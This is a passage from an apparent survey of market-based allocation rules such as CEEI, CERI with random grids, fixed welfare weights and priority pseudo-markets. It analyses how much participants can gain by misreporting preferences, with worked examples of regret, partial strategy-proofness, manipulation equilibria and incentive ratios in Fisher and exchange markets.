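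The market clears only on average, so the organiser must coordinate the budget draws to prevent people who want the same goods from all drawing high budgets at once. Nguyen and colleagues show that she can always keep the excess demand for each good below the size of the largest bundle. If students take five courses, no course is more than four seats over capacity, and she can hold back four seats per course if overfull classes are unacceptable. This limit applies to each course, whereas approximate CEEI bounds the total clearing error.

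When everyone's budget is drawn from the same distribution, CERI is SP-L because it is envy-free. It has no stronger guarantee against misreporting, because every report is still used to calculate prices.

### Rounding the reports to a random grid

Nguyen and colleagues strengthen the guarantee by computing prices from rounded counts of reports. The organiser counts how many people report each type and rounds each count up to the next point on a grid. The grid points are λ apart, and for each type she draws the starting point at random from the whole numbers 1 to λ. She computes CERI prices as if the rounded numbers of people were present, and uses these prices to give each real participant a lottery.

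Suppose 27 people want a place in house A, which has 17 places, and everyone else prefers a house that is free. With a step of 10 and a starting point of 4, the grid points are 4, 14, 24 and 34, so the organiser rounds 27 up to 34. If budgets lie between 1 and 1.2, she sets the price of A at 1.1, at which half of 34 people, or 17, could afford a place. If one person joins or leaves the group that wants A, the count becomes 28 or 26, which still rounds up to 34, so the price stays at 1.1.

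If a participant cannot change the prices, an honest report gets her the best affordable bundle at every budget she might draw. The lottery she gets from an honest report therefore dominates the lottery from any lie, which makes honesty exactly optimal.

A single report matters only if it moves a count across a grid point. In the example, this happens if someone joins when the count is 24 or leaves when it is 25. For any given count, this is possible with two of the ten starting points, or with two of a hundred if the step is 100.

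A coarse grid therefore improves incentives but leaves places empty. In the example, the organiser sets the price as if there were seven extra people. Each of the 27 real people has a half chance of house A, so 3.5 of its 17 places stay empty on average. A step of 100 would add about 50 extra people to the count on average and leave more than half of the house empty. But if 2,700 people want 1,700 places, the same step inflates the count by less than 2 percent on average. In a large market, the step can therefore be large compared with one person's influence but small compared with total demand.

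Nguyen and colleagues choose a step of τ√*n*, where τ is the number of types and *n* the number of participants. They calculate that the probability that any count is close enough to a grid point for one report to matter is at most 3/√*n*. This bound is 3 percent with 10,000 participants and 13 percent with 500.

They call the resulting property uniform strategy-proofness. For every ε > 0, there must be a market size beyond which, whatever people's preferences are, honesty is optimal for all participants at once with probability at least 1 − ε. The randomness comes from the organiser's draw of the grid, whereas SP-L relies on randomness in the other participants' reports to make exact coincidences rare.

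Nguyen and colleagues describe the property as making honesty a dominant strategy for everyone with probability close to one. This slightly overstates the property, because their definition fixes the list of reports before the grid is drawn. For any one grid, some lists of reports still allow a single person to push a count across a grid point.

Their proof also overlooks types that at most one person reports. They define zero as a grid point, so a count of 0 stays at 0, while a count of 1 usually rounds up to a larger number. Suppose a 28th person wants house A most but is the only one with her full ranking. If the starting point for her type is also 4, her count of 1 rounds up to 4. An honest report then makes the organiser set the price for 34 + 4 = 38 people, and her chance of A is 17/38, or 0.45. If she copies the ranking of the other 27, their count rises to 28, which still rounds to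 34, and her chance is 0.50.

The gain from this lie shrinks as the market grows, but honesty is not exactly optimal. Leaving zero out of the grid would solve the problem, although the organiser would then set prices for imaginary people of every unreported type.

### Welfare weights fixed in advance

CERI may need more units of some goods than there are. Echenique and colleagues allow only lotteries that the organiser can carry out with the existing supply. Suppose there is one unit of each of three goods, and two people are each to get nothing with probability 1/4 and each of the three possible pairs of goods with probability 1/4. On average, these lotteries use exactly one unit of each good. But they also require the organiser to hand out 1.5 pairs on average, and any two pairs have a good in common, so the existing supply never allows more than one pair. Under CERI, the organiser could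 carry out these lotteries by adding at most one unit of each good.

Echenique and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing a single lottery over feasible complete allocations. They prove that every feasible finite market has an efficient and envy-free lottery of this kind. Prices can support such a lottery, but each person may need her own price for every complete allocation, so this is no longer a market with equal budgets and common prices.

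The organiser limits the incentive to lie by fixing welfare weights in advance, based on a reference economy that describes the population she expects. Suppose everyone prefers house A to house B, but A has places for only half of them. Half of the people gain 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B, and the other half gain 0.5. If the organiser maximised the unweighted sum of utilities, she would give every place in A to the first group, so everyone would claim to belong to it.

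In the reference economy, an envy-free allocation has to give both groups the same chance of A. Weights of 1 and 2 support this allocation, because a place in A then adds 1 to the weighted sum whoever receives it. Many allocations therefore tie for the maximum, and the organiser picks the one closest to the reference allocation. Everyone keeps a half chance of A, even if the reported shares of the two groups are 52 and 48 percent.

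Since the weights do not depend on the reports, one person's lie can affect the calculation only by changing the share of each reported type, and by at most 1/N in a market of *N* people. Echenique and colleagues bound how far the best allocation can move in response, including the effect of having to allocate whole units. Each type's lottery stays close to its lottery in the reference economy, where nobody envies another type, so a person can gain very little by lying.

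This gives their bound of C(*e* + 1/N) on the gain, where *e* is the distance between the reported economy and the reference. If the participants are random draws from the expected population, *e* is typically about 1/√N, so the bound shrinks at roughly the same rate as Azevedo and Budish's bound for envy-free rules, which holds only on average.

In return, the organiser needs a forecast of the type shares and the supply per person, a complete list of possible types, and the utility that each type gets from every bundle, all beforehand. The participants do not need to know or agree with her forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the allocation is still feasible and efficient for the reported preferences, but people may envy each other or gain by lying.

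Echenique and colleagues report that Alex Citanna and Mich Tvede independently reached a related result in October 2026. In Citanna and Tvede's model, people can start with goods of their own, and fairness depends on what people gain and give up in trade. The model also relies on the best allocation being unique in almost all markets, while Echenique and colleagues allow for ties.

### Priorities and arrivals over time

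Other designers keep a weaker guarantee of truthful reporting and adapt the market to new settings. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (Kornbluth and Kushnir, 2026) extends approximate CEEI to universities that give some students priority, such as students close to graduation or in a course's department. Each course has a cutoff priority level. Students above the cutoff get a seat for free if they want one, students at the cutoff pay a price, and students below it cannot afford a seat.

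The organiser needs only one number *t* per course to set all these prices. Students at priority level *r* pay t − (r − 1)b, or zero if this is negative, where *b* is slightly more than the largest budget. Suppose *b* is 1.1 and there are two levels, with majors at level 2 and everyone else at level 1. If *t* is 0.6, majors pay nothing and the others pay 0.6. If *t* is 1.7, majors pay 0.6 and the others cannot afford their price of 1.7. Because the search still involves one number per course, the bound on the clearing error is the same as for approximate CEEI.

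Priorities can make the outcome inefficient for students. Suppose one student prefers course A but has priority in course B, another prefers B but has priority in A, and each course has one seat. Each may get the course where they have priority, although both would rather swap. Kornbluth and Kushnir prove a weaker form of efficiency in which, apart from market-clearing errors, any change that helps some students and hurts none must put lower-priority students into at least one course.

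The rule remains SP-L because students with the same priority in every course face the same prices and the same lottery over budgets. Within such a group, nobody envies a student with a smaller budget. But this argument applies only within a group, and the groups can be small. Kornbluth and Kushnir's data cover 6,023 students in four years of study and seven colleges. If priorities differed across all 28 combinations of year and college, the average group would have about 215 students.

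Their simulations compare the rule with a random serial dictatorship that serves senior students first and reserves some seats. The rule lowers the share of students who envy someone with the same or lower priority in every course by about 8 percentage points, or almost 500 students. The simulations measure satisfaction and fairness, not how much a student could gain by lying.

In *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching*, Highsmith (2026) designs a market for people who arrive over time and need an immediate match, such as children who need a temporary home. The organiser adds random noise to prices rather than budgets, which also helps when people are indifferent between several options. Earlier arrivals get larger budgets, so each can have a favourite among the remaining options. As a result, a person may envy the lottery of someone who arrived earlier, but not that of anyone who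 arrives in the same period or later.

No such rule can always be efficient in a finite market. If the first child would be equally well off in either of two homes, the organiser may assign the one that the next child needs. Highsmith's guarantee about honesty also applies in the limit. For any given lie, the probability that it either fails to bring a better lottery or leaves the lottery almost unchanged goes to one as the market is replicated.

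### What each rule gives up

| Rule | Efficiency | Capacity limits | Fairness | Promise about honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | After the draw only | Exact | Equal chances in the draw, but possibly large envy afterwards | Exactly strategy-proof |
| Approximate CEEI | After the draw, given the seats actually used | Small total error | Envy limited to one course | SP-L |
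| CERI | Before the draw, judged by rankings | Each good over by less than the largest bundle size | No envy before the draw, limited to one good afterwards | SP-L |
| CERI with a random grid | Only in the limit | As for CERI | As for CERI | Uniformly strategy-proof, apart from the gap for rare types |
| Fixed welfare weights | Before the draw, judged by expected utility | Exact | Almost no envy before the draw if the forecast is good | Nearly optimal for every list of reports close to the forecast |
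| Pseudo-market with priorities | Limited by priorities | As for approximate CEEI | Envy limited to one course, towards students with no higher priority | SP-L |

The grid and the fixed weights work well only if there are few types. In the earlier example with four courses and two courses per student, there are 720 possible rankings of schedules. For 500 students, the grid step τ√n would be about 16,000, so the rounded counts would contain almost no information about what students want. The bound of 3/√n on the chance that a report matters does not depend on the number of types, but having many types makes the allocation much less efficient. If all 720 rankings are equally likely, Nguyen and colleagues' proof guarantees efficiency to within 10 percent, with 90 percent probability, only if there are at least about 1.7 quadrillion students.

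The proof for fixed welfare weights requires *e* to be at most a quarter of the rarest type's share of the population. With 720 equally common types, a market would typically need about 8 million participants to meet this condition, even with a perfect forecast, because the types' shares vary too much by chance in smaller markets.

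## What a measure of manipulability must specify

The theorems do not establish how much a student could gain by misreporting in a school of realistic size. To measure that gain, an organiser must first decide what to assume the student knows, which markets to include, and what units to use. These choices can change which of two rules looks easier to manipulate.

### Regret and what the manipulator knows

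A participant's regret is the most she could have gained by misreporting, given what everyone else reported. If her true type is *t*, her utility function is *u* and the others report *s*, her regret is

max over *r* of u(f(r, s)) − u(f(t, s)).

An agent's regret is never negative, because the truth is one of the reports she can choose. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when regret is zero for every type and every list of reports by the other agents.

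A participant's average gain from misreporting depends on how much she knows about the others' reports, and she would have to know all of them to gain her full regret. Suppose the first person in the Cobb-Douglas example still has a weight of 3/4 on good 1, but the second person's weight is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. The first person's best lie gains her 0.022 if that weight is 1/4, but she cannot gain if it is 3/4, because the two then have the same tastes.

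| What she knows | Her best report on good 1 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's report | 0.583 or 0.75, depending on that report | 0.011 |
| Only that the two weights are equally likely | About 0.67 | 0.005 |
| Only past prices, which she takes as fixed | 0.75 (the truth) | 0 |

An ex post standard limits the worst case, 0.022, while SP-L limits the 0.005. A computer search that tailors a lie to each list of reports overstates what a student with less information could gain. The zero in the last row distinguishes CEEI from the Boston mechanism, under which a student can find a profitable lie just by knowing past admission chances.

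### Size, frequency and units

A measure can count the people who can gain by misreporting or record how much they gain. In the two-person linear market, only the person who values both goods can gain, by up to 40 percent. In the two-person Cobb-Douglas market, both people can gain, but only 3.8 percent each. The Cobb-Douglas market is therefore more manipulable if we count people, but less manipulable if we measure the largest gain.

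Absolute gains also depend on an arbitrary scale. If the person in the linear market values the goods at 6 and 4 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, she buys the same bundles, but her largest gain is 2 instead of 0.2. Adding gains and losses across people makes the problem worse. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the first person's best lie raises her utility by 0.022 and lowers the second person's by 0.039. If the second person's utility were measured in units ten times as large, the loss would be 0.0039, and the lie would appear to increase total utility.

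One remedy is to express the gain as a ratio, as the incentive ratio does. With Cobb-Douglas utility, a 3.8 percent gain is worth as much to her as a 3.8 percent larger budget at the honest prices. Ratios work less well for the pseudo-market. In the quiet-house example, the lie raises expected utility from 9 to almost 9.5, or nearly 6 percent. Adding 10 to the value of every house would not change anyone's choices, but the same gain would then be less than 3 percent. For lotteries, it is safer to divide the gain by the difference between the person's best and worst outcomes, which gives 5 percent here.

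*Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (Cole and Tao, 2018) adds up utilities across people by first scaling each person's utility so that it is proportional to her budget when everyone is honest. If budgets are equal, everyone then has the same utility under honest reporting. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the lie raises one person's utility by 3.8 percent and lowers the other's by 6.8 percent.

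### Comparing rules by where they can be manipulated

In 2013, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed a way to compare the manipulability of two rules without units. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if, at every profile (a list of everyone's true types) where someone can gain by lying under the other rule, someone can also gain by lying under the first. It is more manipulable if there are also profiles where only the first rule can be manipulated.

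Comparing rules by their sets of manipulable profiles is of little use for CEEI because it ignores the size of the gain. In a Cobb-Douglas market with equal supplies of two goods, anyone whose honest bundle contains more of one good than of the other can gain by lying. Almost every profile includes such a person, however many people there are, so almost every profile is manipulable. The comparison also cannot rank two rules unless one rule's set of manipulable profiles contains the other's.

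For example, suppose 200 people divide 100 units of each of two goods. Everyone has a Cobb-Douglas weight of 3/4 on a favourite good, and each good is equally likely to be a person's favourite. Compare CEEI with an "odd-one-out" rule, under which people only name their favourite. Everyone gets an equal share of both goods unless all but one name the same good, in which case the odd one out gets everything.

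- Under CEEI, everyone can gain as long as both tastes are present, but never by more than about 0.002 percent.
- Under the odd-one-out rule, someone can gain at only 402 of the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible profiles. But if everyone has the same favourite, a person who names the other good multiplies her utility by 200.

The odd-one-out rule is far worse than CEEI by the largest possible gain, but CEEI is worse by average regret and by the share of profiles at which someone can gain. Pathak and Sönmez's comparison does not rank the two rules, because when everyone has the same favourite, the odd-one-out rule can be manipulated and CEEI cannot. None of these measures reflects the fact that the odd-one-out rule almost always ignores what people want. It typically gives everyone a utility of 0.50, compared with about 0.57 under CEEI.

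### Partial strategy-proofness

Manipulability can also be measured by which participants can safely be honest. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Partial Strategyproofness*, study rules that assign one object to each person based on rankings. They call a rule *r*-partially strategy-proof if honesty is always optimal for people whose utilities from different objects are far enough apart. Whenever such a person prefers object *a* to object *b*, her utility from *b* must be at most *r* times her utility from *a*, after subtracting the utility of her worst object from both. The largest *r* for which a rule meets this definition is its degree of strategy-proofness, and a degree of 1 means full strategy-proofness.

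Their example uses the Probabilistic Serial mechanism, in which everyone collects probability of their favourite remaining object at the same speed until it runs out. Three people rank three objects in the orders *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *a*, *c*; and *b*, *c*, *a*. If the first person is honest, she gets *a* with probability 3/4 and *c* otherwise. If she ranks *b* first, her chances are 1/2 for *a*, 1/3 for *b* and 1/6 for *c*. If *c* is worth nothing to her, the lie trades a 1/4 chance of *a* for a 1/3 chance of *b*, so she gains only if *b* is worth more than 3/4 as much as *a*. The degree of the mechanism in this setting is exactly 3/4.

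This gives participants usable advice, but it does not carry over well to CEEI, which uses numerical values and not only rankings. In the two-person linear market, let the first person's true values be *a* for good 1 and 1 − *a* for good 2, where *a* is between 1/2 and 1. Her utility from reporting honestly is always 0.5, but she can raise her utility close to 1 − *a*/2 by overstating her value for good 1. Even at *a* = 0.99, when good 1 is worth 99 times as much to her as good 2, she can gain about 1 percent. No *r* above zero satisfies the definition when it is applied to these values.

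Mennle and Seuken prove that a ranking rule has a positive degree only if it is upper invariant, meaning that when a person swaps two neighbouring objects in her ranking, her chances of getting anything she prefers to both do not change. CEEI violates a similar condition, because a person can get more of her favourite good by changing what she reports about a good she likes less. Mennle and Seuken also show that if a rule's degree approaches 1 in large markets, the rule is SP-L, but the reverse need not hold.

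### When everyone misreports

Regret and the measures based on it hold everyone else's report fixed. In *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, Thomson (1979) instead considers what happens when everyone misreports at once. In an equilibrium of this misreporting game, nobody can do better by changing only her own report. Thomson judges a rule's manipulability by the range of allocations that such equilibria can produce.

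Hurwicz had worked out this range for two people and two goods. Each person can claim any preferences that favor more over less and mixtures over extremes. An allocation can then be an equilibrium if neither person trades more than they would under their true preferences at the same rate of exchange.

Suppose the two people with Cobb-Douglas utilities each start with half of each good. At a rate of one for one, each would trade 0.25 units if both reported honestly, so every trade between 0 and 0.25 units is possible in equilibrium. Trades at some other rates are possible too. The best one-for-one trade for the pair gives the honest CEEI allocation, although honest reports are not themselves an equilibrium. In the worst case, both refuse to trade, and each gets a utility of 0.50 instead of 0.57. No equilibrium leaves anyone worse off than an equal split.

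Thomson proves that this range does not shrink when the market is replicated. Let *p* be the price of good 1 in units of good 2. Suppose that in a two-person equilibrium the buyer of good 1 reports a demand of D(p) and the seller reports a supply of S(p). With *k* copies of each person, let every buyer and every seller report, respectively,

[kD(p) + (k − 1)S(p)] / (2k − 1) and [kS(p) + (k − 1)D(p)] / (2k − 1).

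If one buyer subtracts the other buyers' demand from the sellers' total supply, exactly S(p) remains. She therefore faces the same choices as in the two-person market, however large *k* is, and so does every seller. The reported demand and supply curves differ by only (D(p) − S(p))/(2k − 1). Because the reported market is nearly in balance at every price in the relevant range, a small change in one person's report can move the price a long way.

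In a market of 200 people, there is an equilibrium in which everyone trades 0.125, half the honest amount. A buyer who withdraws 0.01 units of demand there lowers the price by about 6 percent, compared with about 0.02 percent if everyone else were honest. Each person's utility in this equilibrium is 0.550, or 3.5 percent below the honest outcome. Yet when everyone else is honest, the best lie using Cobb-Douglas weights gains only about 0.0002 percent. If one person alone returned to honesty, her own utility would fall further, to about 0.540.

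This is consistent with the theorem of Postlewaite and Roberts, which assumes that the others are honest. Here the others' lies restore each person's power over prices. Thomson describes how this could happen in stages. Everyone first misreports slightly, these misreports together change the market each person faces, and larger misreports then become worthwhile.

### When large markets still stay close to competition

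An equilibrium like this needs reports that match each other very closely. Surveying the early results in *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games*, Safra (1983) notes that Otani and Sicilian extended Hurwicz's result to more goods or more people. Safra then studies people who misstate what they own. In large markets, some equilibria come close to almost any honest competitive outcome, as they do when people misreport their preferences.

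Safra also gives a condition under which equilibria of the ownership game can converge only to competitive outcomes. The limiting price must be regular, meaning that a slight change in the reports changes it only slightly. The reports in Thomson's construction fail this kind of condition because demand and supply become equal over a range of prices.

*Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies* (Jackson and Manelli, 1997) allows a person to report any demand that does at least as well as her true demand in some situation she finds plausible, without assuming that people reach an equilibrium. Under certain conditions, all market-clearing prices and allocations for the reported demands approach competitive equilibria for the true preferences as the market grows. An earlier version, *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies* (Jackson and Manelli, 1994), describes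 these conditions as restrictions on what people believe about one another's actions.

Thomson's example shows why beliefs have to be restricted. If people find it plausible that everyone else will submit the finely matched reports, they do better by submitting one too than by reporting honestly, and the outcome does not approach the competitive one. Jackson and Manelli's result therefore reassures an organiser only if participants don't expect such coordination. Students who know roughly how popular each course is, but not how others will distort their reports, have little reason to expect it.

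### Restricting what people can report

The organiser can also prevent some bad equilibria by limiting the form of the reports. In Thomson's 200-person equilibrium, people claim that the two goods complement each other, which Cobb-Douglas weights cannot express. If everyone may report only such weights, there is an equilibrium in which each person reports about 0.749 for their favourite instead of 0.75, and loses only about 0.0002 percent compared with the honest outcome. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove in *The Fisher Market Game* that an equilibrium always exists when people have linear, Cobb-Douglas or Leontief utilities.

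Cole and Tao bound the damage in any such equilibrium for divisible goods. They assume that both true and reported preferences satisfy gross substitutes, so that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another, and that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. With *m* goods and *n* people with equal budgets, total utility on their common scale is at worst the honest total divided by

e^(m/n).

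The loss is at most 1 percent with two goods and 200 people, and at most about 10 percent with 50 goods and 500 people. The bound may not apply to real course allocation, where seats are indivisible and timetables can violate gross substitutes. It does not hold for Leontief utilities, for which total utility can fall by a factor of at least *m* even in large markets.

In *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) measure collective harm by how far lying lowers the geometric mean of people's utilities, which CEEI maximises when reports are honest. The percentage fall does not depend on the units of anyone's utility. With linear utilities, lying can reduce the mean by at most a factor of 2, however many people and goods there are. The proof compares each person's honest bundle with what she gets in equilibrium.

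1. Let ρ be the ratio of a person's honest utility to her equilibrium utility. If she returned to reporting her true values for the goods in her honest bundle, she could afford some fraction of that bundle. She does not gain by doing so, so ρ is at most the bundle's cost at the resulting prices, in budgets.
2. Her change of report can raise the combined price of the goods that become dearer by at most one budget. So ρ is at most 1 plus the cost of her honest bundle at the equilibrium prices.
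3. The honest bundles together make up the entire supply, which costs *n* budgets. Averaged over everyone, ρ is therefore at most 2, and the geometric mean of the ratios cannot exceed their average.

With Leontief utilities, the mean can fall by a factor of *n*. Brânzei and colleagues show that the Trading Post rule can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero. Each person divides her budget among the goods, subject to a tiny minimum bid, and receives a share of each good in proportion to her spending on it. Changing her bids doesn't affect the others' spending, whereas under CEEI her report may change how the computer allocates everyone's spending.

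They also construct linear markets in which the mean falls by a factor approaching e^(1/e), or about 1.44, as the numbers of people and goods grow together. In one such market, 100 people each have a different favourite good. Of these people, 37 value only their favourite. The other 63 also value each of those 37 people's favourites, but at one hundred-millionth of the value of their own. Two further people share another good, and one of them would also buy the 63 people's favourites if their prices fell far enough.

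When everyone is honest, each of the 100 people gets all of their favourite good. In the bad equilibrium, each of the 63 understates the value of her favourite, gets all of it for 0.02 of her budget, and spends the rest on the 37 goods she hardly wants. This raises her utility by about four parts in a billion. Together, they drive up the prices of those goods so much that each of the other 37 people loses more than 60 percent of their utility. The geometric mean of utility across all 102 people falls by about 30 percent.

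A gain of four billionths is probably too small to make anyone lie in this market, because even a little effort spent working out the lie would outweigh it. Thomson's equilibrium is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a person who reported honestly while everyone else lied would lose nearly 2 percent of her utility.

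## The incentive ratio: the largest possible gain

The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which one participant can multiply her utility by misreporting, over all markets of a given kind. In the earlier notation, it is

sup u(f(r, s)) / u(f(t, s)),

where "sup" means the least upper bound over all markets in the class, all true types *t* with their utility functions *u*, all lists *s* of the others' reports and all misreports *r*. A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. Ning Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Jie Zhang introduced the measure in 2011.

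The incentive ratio doesn't take into account how likely each market is, so one contrived market can determine it. Like regret, it is calculated as if the manipulator knows everyone else's report and finds her best lie. If several allocations clear the market after she lies, the calculation uses the one she likes best.

The classic results are for Fisher markets, where people spend fixed budgets of money on divisible goods. CEEI is a Fisher market with equal budgets. *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets* (2012) gives the ratios for linear and Cobb-Douglas utilities, and *Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) also covers Leontief utilities.

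| Utility | Incentive ratio | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | e^(1/e), about 1.44 | 44% |
| Linear | 2 | 100% |
| Leontief | 2 | 100% |

Requiring equal budgets does not lower any of these values. A ratio of 2 means that, in the market where misreporting helps most, an agent's best misreport benefits it as much as doubling its budget would at the prices that result from honest reports.

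### The Cobb-Douglas bound

Suppose a person's true weights are a₁, …, aₘ, she reports weights b₁, …, bₘ, and everyone else together spends cⱼ on good *j*. There is one unit of each good, so she receives bⱼ/(bⱼ + cⱼ) of good *j* instead of aⱼ/(aⱼ + cⱼ). To find how much the lie multiplies her utility, multiply together one factor for each good:

[(bⱼ/aⱼ) × (aⱼ + cⱼ)/(bⱼ + cⱼ)]^aⱼ.

1. If bⱼ is at most aⱼ, she gets no more of good *j* than before. The factor is then at most 1, and leaving it out can only raise the product.
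2. If bⱼ is larger than aⱼ, the second fraction is below 1, so the factor is at most (bⱼ/aⱼ)^aⱼ.
3. For every positive *x*, log x is at most x/e, with equality at x = e. Setting x = bⱼ/aⱼ shows that the factor is at most e^(bⱼ/e).
4. The reported weights add up to 1, so the product of these factors is at most e^(1/e).

The steps also show that in the worst market, her true weight on good 1 is 1/e, or about 0.37, but she reports almost 1. Her spending hardly affects the price of good 1 because so many people buy it, while almost nobody else wants good 2.

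For example, suppose 1,000 other people each spend a billionth of their budget on good 2. If she reports honestly, she spends 63 percent of her budget on good 2 and gets nearly all of that good. If she reports a weight of only 0.1 percent on good 2, she still gets 99.9 percent of it and can afford 2.7 times as much of good 1, which raises her utility by 44 percent.

She can gain this much despite the 1,000 other people because they barely compete for good 2. If together they spent a tenth of one person's budget on it, her best lie would gain her 16 percent. The gain would fall to 2 percent if they spent one whole budget, and to 0.04 percent if they spent ten.

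### Why a lie can at most double a linear utility

For linear utilities, the proof compares what the manipulator's new bundle costs with what it would have cost at the honest prices.

1. Consider the goods that become cheaper because of her lie. Anyone else who was buying one of them now gets more value for money from it than from any good that did not become cheaper, and so spends a whole budget on the cheaper goods. The others together therefore spend at least as much on these goods as before.
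2. With one unit of each good, the prices of the cheaper goods add up to the total spending on them. The others do not spend less, so the entire fall in this sum comes from a cut in her own spending. The fall is therefore at most one budget.
3. Her new bundle costs one budget at the new prices. At the honest prices it would cost more by at most *s* budgets, where *s* is her largest share of any good that became cheaper.
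4. At the honest prices, 1 + *s* budgets would buy 1 + *s* times her honest utility. The lie therefore multiplies her utility by at most 1 + *s*, and *s* cannot exceed 1.

This argument rearranges the inequalities that Chen and colleagues use to prove a bound of 2. Their bound holds whenever goods are gross substitutes for every buyer, even if the buyers have different kinds of utility function.

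If doubling a bundle also doubles its utility, a buyer can multiply her utility by at most 2 minus her share of all the money in the market by misreporting. With *n* equal budgets, this limit is 2 − 1/*n*, so in a two-person market each person can gain at most 50 percent. In the earlier two-person linear market, the first person's gain approaches this limit if she values both goods equally.

*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives markets with incentive ratios arbitrarily close to 2 − 1/*n* for any *n*. In its ten-person market, one person values three goods at 10, 9 and 0, and the nine others each value them at 0, 1 and 9. If everyone reports honestly, the first person spends her whole budget on good 1 and gets a utility of 10. The others together pay 0.9 for good 2 and 8.1 for good 3.

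She can instead claim that good 1 is almost worthless to her and that she values the other two goods much as the nine others do. If she reports a slightly lower value for good 3 than they do, the computer buys her good 2 rather than good 3. She gets good 1 for almost nothing and nearly all of good 2 at a price of about 1. Her utility is almost 19, or 1.9 times as high as before.

### Market share and market size

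Adding more people with the same tastes as the other nine, and adjusting the values to match, brings the ratio closer to 2. Copying the whole ten-person market moves it away from 2, because each copy adds another person who wants good 1.

| Copies | People | Largest gain | Her share of good 1 after her best lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 15% | 31% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
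| 100 | 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.55% |

Good 1 is the only good that becomes cheaper, so the last column is *s*, which limits her gain. Once she has honest twins, they buy more of good 1 as its price falls, so she no longer gets all of it for almost nothing. Her gain and her share both eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of copies. For linear utilities, a bound based on market share therefore cannot in general shrink faster than 1/*k*. In the replicated Cobb-Douglas market, however, the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*².

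*Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) also links the worst case to market size through a buyer's share. When goods are gross substitutes, the paper's limit on the gain falls linearly with the buyer's largest share of any good, so it goes to zero in a large market. A group that lies together can multiply utility by at most 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is now the group's largest share of any good. If that share is 1 percent, the group can gain at most about 1 percent, and if it is half, the group can at most double its utility.

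These bounds, like Cole and Tao's, may not hold for real courses. If they did, a student who could get only one of the 90 seats in a course would gain at most about 1.1 percent by misreporting.

### Goods that people need together

With Leontief utilities, even someone with a tiny share of every good can nearly double her utility by misreporting. Suppose 100 people with equal budgets share one unit of each of two goods. One person needs good 1 and only a negligible amount of good 2. Each of the other 99 needs 0.99 units of good 1 for every unit of good 2.

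If everyone is honest, good 1 costs 100 budgets per unit and good 2 is almost free, so she gets about 1 percent of good 1. If she instead claims to need one unit of good 2 for every 1.99 units of good 1, good 2 costs 100 budgets per unit and good 1 is free, so she gets 1.99 percent of good 1. This almost doubles her utility, even though she holds less than 2 percent of each good in both cases.

Step 1 of the linear proof fails in this market. Good 1 becomes free, but the others do not spend more on it, because they can use it only together with good 2.

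The gain is this large only because demand at honest prices almost exactly uses up the supply of both goods, so a small change in demand determines which good is scarce. Her best lie would gain only 9 percent if the others needed 0.9 units of good 1 for each unit of good 2, and nothing if they needed equal amounts.

Chen and colleagues prove that the incentive ratio in Leontief markets is below 2. They show that for every such market, there is a market with two buyers and two goods whose ratio is at least as high, and then calculate the upper limit for these small markets. This reduction works because the incentive ratio does not depend on how likely each market is.

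The ratio has no upper limit for some other utilities. Chen and colleagues construct an example in which a buyer's interest in a good drops sharply after a certain amount. One version with equal budgets has 100 people and two goods. One person values both goods equally. Each of the others badly wants about a hundredth of good 2 and values both goods equally beyond that amount.

If everyone reports honestly, each good costs 50 budgets, and she can buy 0.02 units in total. Suppose she instead claims to value good 2 about 199 times as much as good 1. The price of good 1 then falls to about 0.5 budgets, and the price of good 2 rises to about 99.5. The others spend their whole budgets on good 2, which they badly want, so she gets all of good 1 for half her budget. Her utility is about 50 times as high as under honest reporting, and this factor grows with the number of people.

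### When people sell goods for their income

Fixed budgets also limit the ratio. In an exchange economy, by contrast, each person's income is the market value of the goods she brings, so a false report can change incomes as well as prices.

*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2018) gives an example in which two people with Cobb-Douglas utilities trade three goods. The first person owns 99 percent of good 1 and 1 percent of each of the other two goods, and the second person owns the rest. The first person's true weights on the three goods are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but she reports 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05. The second person's weights are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

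By claiming to want mostly the good she owns, she raises its price from two thirds of the price of good 2 to three times the price of good 2. Her income rises from about half of the second person's income to more than two and a half times the second person's income. The lie increases her utility by about 50 percent, which is more than anyone can gain by lying in a Cobb-Douglas market with fixed budgets.

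Polak also shows that without further restrictions, the ratio in exchange economies is unbounded for all three kinds of utility. In the Cobb-Douglas proof, one person owns all of good 1 and wants both goods equally. The other owns all of good 2 and puts a weight of, say, 0.01 on good 1. If the first person claims to want only good 1, the price of good 2 falls to zero and the other person has no income. The first person can then receive the entire supply of both goods, which multiplies her utility by 14. This factor grows without limit as the other person's weight on good 1 shrinks towards zero.

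This large gain depends on which equilibrium the organiser chooses, as well as on the lie. The first person gets it only if the organiser gives her, for free, a good that she claims not to want. If she admits to any interest in good 2, the market has a normal equilibrium and her gain is at most 41 percent. In Polak's Leontief example, the honest and supposedly false reports are identical, so the whole gain comes from choosing a different equilibrium. Polak acknowledges that in the linear example, the choice of equilibrium may matter more than the lie.

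The Cobb-Douglas ratio is bounded again if everyone owns some of every good and at least one person reports wanting each good. With two goods it is e^(1/e), as in Fisher markets, and with more goods it is at most the number of goods. CEEI does not have the income problem even if the organiser hands out equal shares of every good instead of money, because everyone's shares are worth the same at any prices.

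### Cake cutting

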